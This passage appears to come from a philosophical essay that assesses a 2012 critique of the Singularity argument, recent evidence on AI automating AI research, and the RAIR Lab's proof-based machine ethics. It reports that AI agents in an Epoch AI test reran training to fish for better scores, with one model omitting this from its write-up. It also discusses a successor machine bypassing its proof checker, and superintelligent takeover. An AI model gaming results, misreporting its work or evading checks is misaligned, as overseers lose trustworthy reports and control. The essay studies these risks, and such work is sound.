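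Computer-checked proofs are closer to what the authors asked for. In a formal language such as Lean, one can write a program and have the computer check a proof that it meets its specification. Finding the proof is often harder than writing the program. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026, with formal versions of many of the proofs. One result, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), is an algorithm that multiplies integers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, which most experts had thought impossible. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A proof checker rejects a proof with such an error, so the withdrawals are no reason to doubt the proofs that have passed one.

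In the podcast, Bringsjord challenged anyone who thinks that mathematicians work by algorithm to produce AIs that make meaningful contributions to the formal sciences, and said "it's never happened". This was already too strong in 2022, since William McCune's theorem-proving program EQP had settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s, in 1996. These results make it plainly false now. Bringsjord can still hold that human minds exceed every Turing machine, but he can no longer support this by saying that machines have not contributed to mathematics.

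Bringsjord had devised the Lovelace test with Bello and David Ferrucci. A machine passes if it makes something remarkable that earlier work did not anticipate, and if its designers, knowing every detail of the system, cannot explain how it did so. He doubted that any AI would ever pass with a full-length novel or with work at the frontiers of mathematics. An algorithm that overturns what experts believed plausibly satisfies the first condition. Whether it satisfies the second depends on what counts as an explanation. Bringsjord held that engineers who set up the training and know the data already know what is inside the system. If that counts as an explanation, no trained system could pass, whatever it discovered.

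### AI that works on AI

The second premise is that if there is AI, it will create AI+. The authors saw no reason to believe this in 2012. There is now some direct evidence for it, because AI companies use their systems to develop the next ones.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out long programming tasks on their own. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI estimated that the agents' completion rate for delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so part of the rise may come from better choices of task. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks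 but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when checking training runs, but failed 75 per cent of the time on complex code of the kind that runs finished models.

The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgement. They said the ideas that they discussed behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, had come from people, but that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

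In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye of the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could produce such ideas alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access. Each model had to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training, and the technique had to beat a strong existing method. Owen and Bye compared the results with a technique, recently published by human researchers and unseen by either model, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

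On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain. But its method made training much slower, and at equal training times the part of its gain that counted was only 15 per cent. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol did not mention its own in its write-up. Two newer models that had apparently memorised the human technique did not match it either, so the models had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as having them.

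This is a single task, and the next models may do better. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gives similar evidence from two case studies. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both.

Agents may still speed up research that people direct. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its historical rate and found that performance on clearly defined tasks was improving 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI points out that METR did not run a controlled experiment, that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the gain might not extend to research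 with less clear goals. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues from METR's report that the company has already crossed this threshold.

The poor results on new ideas are mainly evidence against the view that human-level AI already exists. They are weaker evidence against the second premise, which is about a machine that matches people. By definition, such a machine could do what human AI researchers do, including the work that Sol and Fable 5 could not do. Unless human researchers would also be unable to make further progress at that point, the step from AI to AI+ looks more likely than not.

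### Whether the growth would last

The third premise, that AI+ will create AI++, is harder to support because it requires improvement to continue far beyond the human level. Chalmers supports it by arguing that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example is Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that Turing's advantage was in design, and that many people may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

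Thorstad holds that sustained, accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. He gives several reasons to think it unlikely. One is that good ideas become harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies obtained over forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014 only by spending vastly more, because their research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad thinks cleverer researchers would not escape this, because the problems themselves get harder.

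Research may also stall at whatever step is hard to improve. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would run only ten times faster. OpenAI's uneven success rates suggest that laboratories could face such bottlenecks. Growth also faces limits such as energy, money and the size of atoms. Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues' work on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

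Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity to name a plausible measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and wrote that nobody had named one. METR's task lengths are now a candidate, having grown 1,440-fold in four years, from 30 seconds to 12 hours. Thorstad could answer that a twelve-hour task may be little more than a series of one-hour tasks, and that four years is a short time over which to judge a trend. His own example of a misleading curve is world population, which grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a 1960 model predicted it would become infinite in 2026. Further AI progress may also be hard to measure, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

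Thorstad's objections are strongest against an intelligence explosion that takes months or a few years, but the 2012 paper allows a century. He calculates that growth of 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to multiply intelligence by a thousand, if intelligence can be measured on such a scale. At 10 per cent a year it would take about 73 years. Diminishing returns could prevent even that growth, but S does not require the runaway growth that he mainly attacks.

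### What separates human intelligence from AI+

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello thought they needed a more principled argument in addition to their record of failures. They use L for a machine's level of intelligence and treat humans (HI) as biological machines. They argue that believers who defend the three premises as probable must claim to know that machines more intelligent than humans, with L(HI) < L(AI+), will probably arrive. To know this, believers must know what the difference in intelligence consists in. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello had "scoured" believers' writings and found not "even an atom of an account" of it. In their view, asserting the difference anyway means believing without the normal prerequisites, which they consider the core of fideism.

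Bringsjord and his co-authors argue that believers must say which functions AI+ could compute and humans could not. Speed does not count, so they set aside machines that beat everyone at chess or intelligence tests. An algorithm for perfect chess has long been known, so aliens who played it on faster hardware would not impress them. They also expected that computers would soon coordinate every vehicle on the planet, but called such computers "just fast processors" whose core functionality is "rather trivial".

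People can know that two things differ in degree without knowing what the difference consists in. They used thermometers to rank bodies by temperature long before physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules. Bringsjord and his co-authors themselves rank a toddler above the machines of 2012 without an account of what the toddler had that the machines lacked.

Chalmers's objection to the companion paper, that computational class is too far from the ordinary notion of intelligence, also applies to the demand for a difference in computable functions. That demand would even make mathematics trivial, because a simple program can list every string of symbols in order of length, check each one, and eventually find every formal proof. If having an algorithm for perfect chess makes good play unimpressive, having this program makes every mathematician's formal proofs unimpressive too.

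Vinge answered differently. He agreed that the software of 2012, run very fast, would be an absurd candidate for superintelligence. He found it harder to accept that a computer could run an intellect equal to a human's at all, and Turing's test is a moderately good criterion for that. If a machine that passed the test then ran at a hundred times human speed, it would get through a forty-year career in under five months. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" because he expected superhuman intelligence to involve a lot more, but it is a goal as specific as the Turing test. It does not meet the paper's standard, which excludes speed, and Chalmers's definition would not count it as AI+ either. It would still be weighty in the paper's sense, since people would certainly change their plans if they expected such a machine.

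Believers have a better answer when machines solve problems that defeated experts. Mathematicians had worked on fast multiplication for decades, and they lacked an idea, not a quicker way to carry out one they had. Bringsjord could say that people might have found the algorithm with more time, but we rank human mathematicians by what they solve, and we don't withdraw credit because a rival might eventually have solved the same problem. Vinge had already complained in his commentary that people call milestones trivial only after machines have reached them.

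Such results show a difference in only one field. The same generation of systems could not match a single published technique in machine learning. A description of AI+ must therefore cover performance in every field. Good's definition already does this, since his ultraintelligent machine far surpasses people at *all* intellectual activities. If "far surpasses" is weakened to "surpasses", the definition describes AI+. It does not explain how such a machine would work, but it does specify what we would observe if one existed. Bringsjord and his co-authors quote Good's definition two pages before reporting that they found no account of the difference.

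### From probable premises to a probable conclusion

The conclusion can be improbable even if each premise is probable. Three steps at 60 per cent each give it a probability of only about 22 per cent, yet it would still count as probable under the weakest-link principle. Three equally probable steps would each need a probability above 79 per cent to make the conclusion more likely than not.

Bringsjord could refuse to multiply Chisholm's grades, since he does not regard them as points between 0 and 1, but the difficulty would remain. Suppose three coins are each weighted to land heads six times in ten. "This coin will land heads" is probable by the paper's own description of the grades, because a rational agent would bet on it at even odds. The same agent would not bet at even odds that all three will land heads. Any system of grades has to reflect this difference, and a weakest-link rule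 fails to, because it makes three heads probable as well.

Because of this mistake, a believer can satisfy weak rationalism, and so escape the charge of fideism, while accepting a conclusion that is probably false. A better test is how likely the whole sequence is. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence since 2012 makes AI within the century 90 per cent likely, and AI+ 80 per cent likely given AI. S is then more likely than not only if the last step, to AI++ before the century ends, is at least about 70 per cent likely. If Thorstad persuades someone that this step is 50 per cent likely, they should give S a probability of only 36 per cent.

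## How the paper fits with the laboratory's machine ethics

Bringsjord directs much of his laboratory's work at machines that reason about right and wrong, because he thinks that even machines well short of superintelligence can be dangerous.

He explained this in a reply to Bill Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had argued in 2000 that robotics and other new technologies would probably doom humanity. Joy relied on an argument by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, about what would happen if machines came to do everything better than people. If we let the machines make the decisions, we may grow so dependent on them that we cannot switch them off. If we keep control, it may pass to a small elite that no longer needs everyone else. Bringsjord answered in 2008 that the future may be dark, but that we cannot know this from Joy's reasoning. He wrote that we should fear what some people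 may do with robots, not the robots themselves. He therefore shares part of Kaczynski's worry about the elite, although he rejects the argument.

The 2012 paper has a similar warning in a footnote. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello imagine machines that have access to all the world's digital information, break through every privacy restriction and read everyone's email to prevent crimes. They think such machines may even be likely. They deny only that the machines would be superintelligent, because the machines would do nothing fundamentally new.

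In the lecture slides *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) reduced the worry to the equation powerful + autonomous + intelligent = dangerous. Bringsjord and his colleague Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu call this the PAID problem. In their part of *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), they add that such machines could destroy all of humanity even if their intelligence is not superhuman.

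### What the encyclopedia entry says about the future

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Artificial Intelligence*, and its last section is milder about the Singularity than the 2012 paper. They report the Good–Chalmers argument, say it appears to be valid, and decline to judge its premises. They do not accuse anyone of relying on faith, and object only that neither Good nor Chalmers rigorously explains how one class of machines creates a more powerful one.

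They then turn to Bostrom, who argues that the first superintelligence could have goals unlike ours and reasons to acquire resources without limit, including those we need to live. They call the arrival of superintelligence the most vulnerable premise, and add that the Good–Chalmers argument perhaps provides a basis for it.

The philosopher John Searle dismissed Bostrom's fears, arguing that computers are not conscious and so cannot have real malice. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu reply that engineers can build formal counterparts of desires, and that a machine acting on these can kill without being conscious. Similarly, a chess program can beat a person without feeling anything.

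This is a good reply to Searle, but it also weakens the 2012 paper's demand that believers name a function that AI+ could compute and humans could not. A machine could outmanoeuvre us in a war by computing only functions that we could compute too, given enough time, so safety depends on what the machine can do before we can respond.

### Acting only on what can be proved permissible

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that robots should perform only actions that they can prove permissible. People first choose an ethical code, which may be utilitarian, Kantian or religious, or a set of hospital rules. Engineers then express this code in a deontic logic, a logic with symbols for obligation and permission. They add formulas for general facts, such as the order of events in time, and for local ones,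 such as the hospital's floor plan. Before acting, the robot tries to prove from these formulas that the action is permissible. If it cannot reach a verdict, it stops and consults its human overseers.

The simplest deontic logic can express "it ought to be that the patient lives" but not who ought to bring this about. Bringsjord and his colleagues therefore used a logic based on work by John Horty, which can also express "this robot ought to see to it that the patient lives".

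Their example has two robots in an intensive-care unit. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, and could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five other people. Robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain, and could delay an expensive drug to save the hospital money. The best outcome is proper care for both patients. The example includes four candidate ethical codes.

| Code | What R1 ought to do | What R2 ought to do | Does the best outcome follow? |
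|---|---|---|---|
| J | End life support | (no rule) | No |
| O | (no rule) | Give the drug on time | No |
| J* | End life support | Delay the drug | No |
| O* | Maintain life support | Give the drug on time | Yes |

The proof for O* runs as follows.

1. Suppose that O* is in force.
2. O* includes O, so R2 ought to see to it that the drug is not delayed.
3. O* adds that R1 ought to see to it that life support does not end.
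4. The robots fulfil these obligations, so R1 maintains life support and R2 gives the drug.
5. Together these two actions bring about the best outcome.

The proof fails under O alone because O has no rule for R1 and is consistent with R1 ending life support. The overseers learn from this that a code can contain only benevolent rules and still leave a patient unprotected.

The fourth step is an assumption about the robots, not about ethics. Strictly, Bringsjord and his colleagues assume only that robots fulfil "stringent" obligations, meaning obligations they are obliged to have. They leave it to a person with reasoning software to establish that the obligations are stringent. The laboratory later studied how the assumption could fail. Bringsjord and Giancola describe an "akratic", or weak-willed, robot, whose desire to do something forbidden overrides its belief that it ought to do something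 else. To prevent this, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu want to build the ethical code into the robot's operating system, so that all its other software has to comply.

Suspending behaviour is also not always safe. If R1 stops to ask for advice, the life support keeps running, but if R2 stops, its patient goes without the drug, which is the harm O was meant to prevent. The laboratory, called the RAIR Lab, discusses a similar case in which a robot that must help all injured soldiers finds two but has only one health pack, and should not freeze and help neither.

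### When people break the rules

Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged a harder problem, which Roderick Chisholm, the source of the 2012 paper's scale of support, published in 1963. In his example, Jones ought to perform a life-saving operation. It ought to be that, if he operates, he tells the patient he will. If he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. Jones does not operate. These statements are consistent, and the situation has probably happened. But in standard deontic logic the first two statements imply that Jones ought to tell the patient and the last two imply that he ought not to, and the logic does not allow both.

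This matters for a robot that acts on proofs, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. After one lapse by one surgeon, the robot could prove every action permissible. Other deontic logics avoid the contradiction, and in 2006 the group was trying to adapt them. A valid proof therefore protects people only if the logic it uses can handle cases where people misbehave.

The method also doesn't guard against the danger Bringsjord identifies in his reply to Joy, which comes from the people who write a robot's instructions. Proofs can stop a robot from departing from those instructions, but he and his colleagues expressed no preference among ethical theories, and wrote that the overseers in their hospital would "(hopefully!)" require O*. A robot under J* would carry out its cruel code just as reliably.

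### Double effect and the laboratory's later work

The laboratory has since formalised more complicated principles. According to the RAIR Lab's list of publications, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord published a model of the doctrine of double effect in 2017, and the group followed it with models of self-sacrifice and of a "triple effect". The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, permits a harmful action if certain conditions hold. One condition is that the agent intends only to prevent something much worse and the harm is a side effect.

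Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's 2023 example is set in a freight yard staffed by robots. A runaway train is about to destroy five of them, and another robot can divert it onto a track where it will destroy one. The robot proves that the doctrine permits this and flips the switch.

Louise Dennis, a co-author of the 2023 paper, points out that correct reasoning is not enough, so she wants engineers to test the ethical knowledge they put into a system as well. The doctrine forbids any action with a harmful *intended* consequence, however good the overall result. For example, a smart home may have to turn on the lights so that a family can escape at night. If its engineers have listed the use of electricity as a harm but have not recorded it as unintended, the system will correctly conclude that it must leave the family in the dark.

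Bringsjord argues in *On the Dark (Linguistic) Arts Practiced by Today's Large Language Models* (2024) that language models, which now dominate AI, practise deception, flattery and sophistry, and should not be its foundation. He and Govindarajulu had argued the year before that machine learning alone cannot automate ethics, because ethical principles are statements that one has to reason from.

### The same demand for proof

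In 2006 Bringsjord and his colleagues distrusted testing because a robot can pass every trial and still misbehave later, whereas a proof rules this out if its premises are true. The strong rationalism of the 2012 paper holds beliefs to the same standard. According to the 2012 paper, one of its authors used Chisholm's grades in Slate, a program for constructing arguments. Slate is also one of the systems that Bringsjord and his colleagues recommended to the human overseers in 2006.

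The demand for proof is more reasonable for robots than for forecasts, because forecasters cannot choose a future that is easy to prove things about. Engineers can choose a simple design, restrict the robot to one hospital and reject any action they cannot analyse.

A missing proof also has different consequences in the two cases. If a robot cannot prove that an action is permissible, it does not act, which is usually cautious. If we cannot prove that superintelligent machines will arrive, then under strong rationalism we should not believe that they will, and anyone who then ignored the possibility would be taking a risk. The 2006 method is cautious because it puts the burden of proof on those who say that something is safe, while the 2012 paper puts it on those who expect something momentous.

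### Preparing without believing

People can prepare for superintelligence without believing that it will arrive, just as they can for an asteroid strike. Chalmers replied to two commentators who thought other dangers deserved the attention that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people or so should be thinking hard about it now. This would leave thousands free to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

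Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a singularity is 1 per cent, that half of all singularities would kill everyone, and that the work of a hundred people would avert one such disaster in a hundred. The work then lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 1 in 20,000. With eight billion people alive, that would save 400,000 lives on average. The argument differs from Pascal's wager, which the 2012 paper sets aside, because the stakes are finite and the probability matters. If the chance of a singularity were one in a trillion, the work would save only 0.00004 lives on average, and the hundred people should do other work.

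The estimate of how much the work would help is the weakest of these numbers. Chalmers concedes that the work might not improve the outcome significantly, but says we cannot judge this without a good deal of thinking first. His argument justifies a small initial effort better than a large permanent one.

The charge of fideism does not affect this argument. Someone who finds S counterbalanced gives it far more than a 1 per cent chance, and even "highly unlikely", the phrase in the 2012 paper, need not mean less than 1 per cent. Bringsjord's later claim that the Singularity is impossible would defeat the argument only for someone almost certain that he is right.

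Vinge's advice to plan by scenarios also lets people prepare without settling on a forecast. He expected automation to take over human abilities gradually, barring war or technological surprises, and thought that teams of people and computers might guide the Singularity's arrival. A planner could consider three scenarios: armed robots of ordinary intelligence, the all-seeing machines of the 2012 footnote, and AI++. The planner could then shift effort between them as machines pass milestones. The 2012 paper gave two milestones, conversing at a toddler's level and programming at a novice's. Machines have passed both, so a planner who had adopted these milestones would now give more weight to the third scenario.

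### Machines more capable than their makers

A great advantage of using proofs to control such machines is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu describe checking as little more than matching each step against a list of permitted forms of inference. A simple program could therefore check the reasoning of a machine far more intelligent than the people who wrote the program.

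More capable machines could also find proofs faster. Bringsjord and colleagues expected a robot to need at most about four million formulas, which they thought existing software could handle quickly enough. They admitted that richer logics would be slower, and even Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human being needs a richer logic than their hospital example. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) notes that researchers have studied the complexity of deontic logic relatively little, so nobody can say with confidence how the method would scale.

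The premises are a more serious difficulty. The hospital proof works because people listed the actions in advance and labelled the outcomes. A machine much cleverer than its makers would think of actions that nobody had listed. If the code covered only the listed actions, the machine could do nothing new, and its intelligence would be wasted. If the code had a general rule against harm, the machine would have to predict the effects of each new action, and these predictions would be premises in its proofs. The checker could confirm that the conclusion followed from the predictions, but the overseers might not be able to tell whether the predictions were true. Dennis's problem with the smart home would then arise for plans that no engineer understood.

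Gödel also proved that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, which creates a problem for a machine that builds its own successor. If the successor reasons in the same system, the first machine cannot use that system to prove that the successor will never derive a contradiction, from which it could "prove" a forbidden action permissible. The first machine could still make the successor submit each proof to the old checker, but then safety depends on the successor being unable to replace or bypass the checker.

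Other people may build powerful machines without such ethics. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu worry that these could "pulverize" the ethical ones, and they suggest making the ethical machines more powerful and intelligent, as "guardians" of humanity. They have not yet chosen the guardians' ethical code because they find that the main ethical theories contradict one another. The laboratory's own equation implies that the guardians would be dangerous unless their ethics held, and they would have to be more capable than any rival. The laboratory therefore needs to know how well ethics by proof holds up as machines become more capable, even if they never reach AI++.
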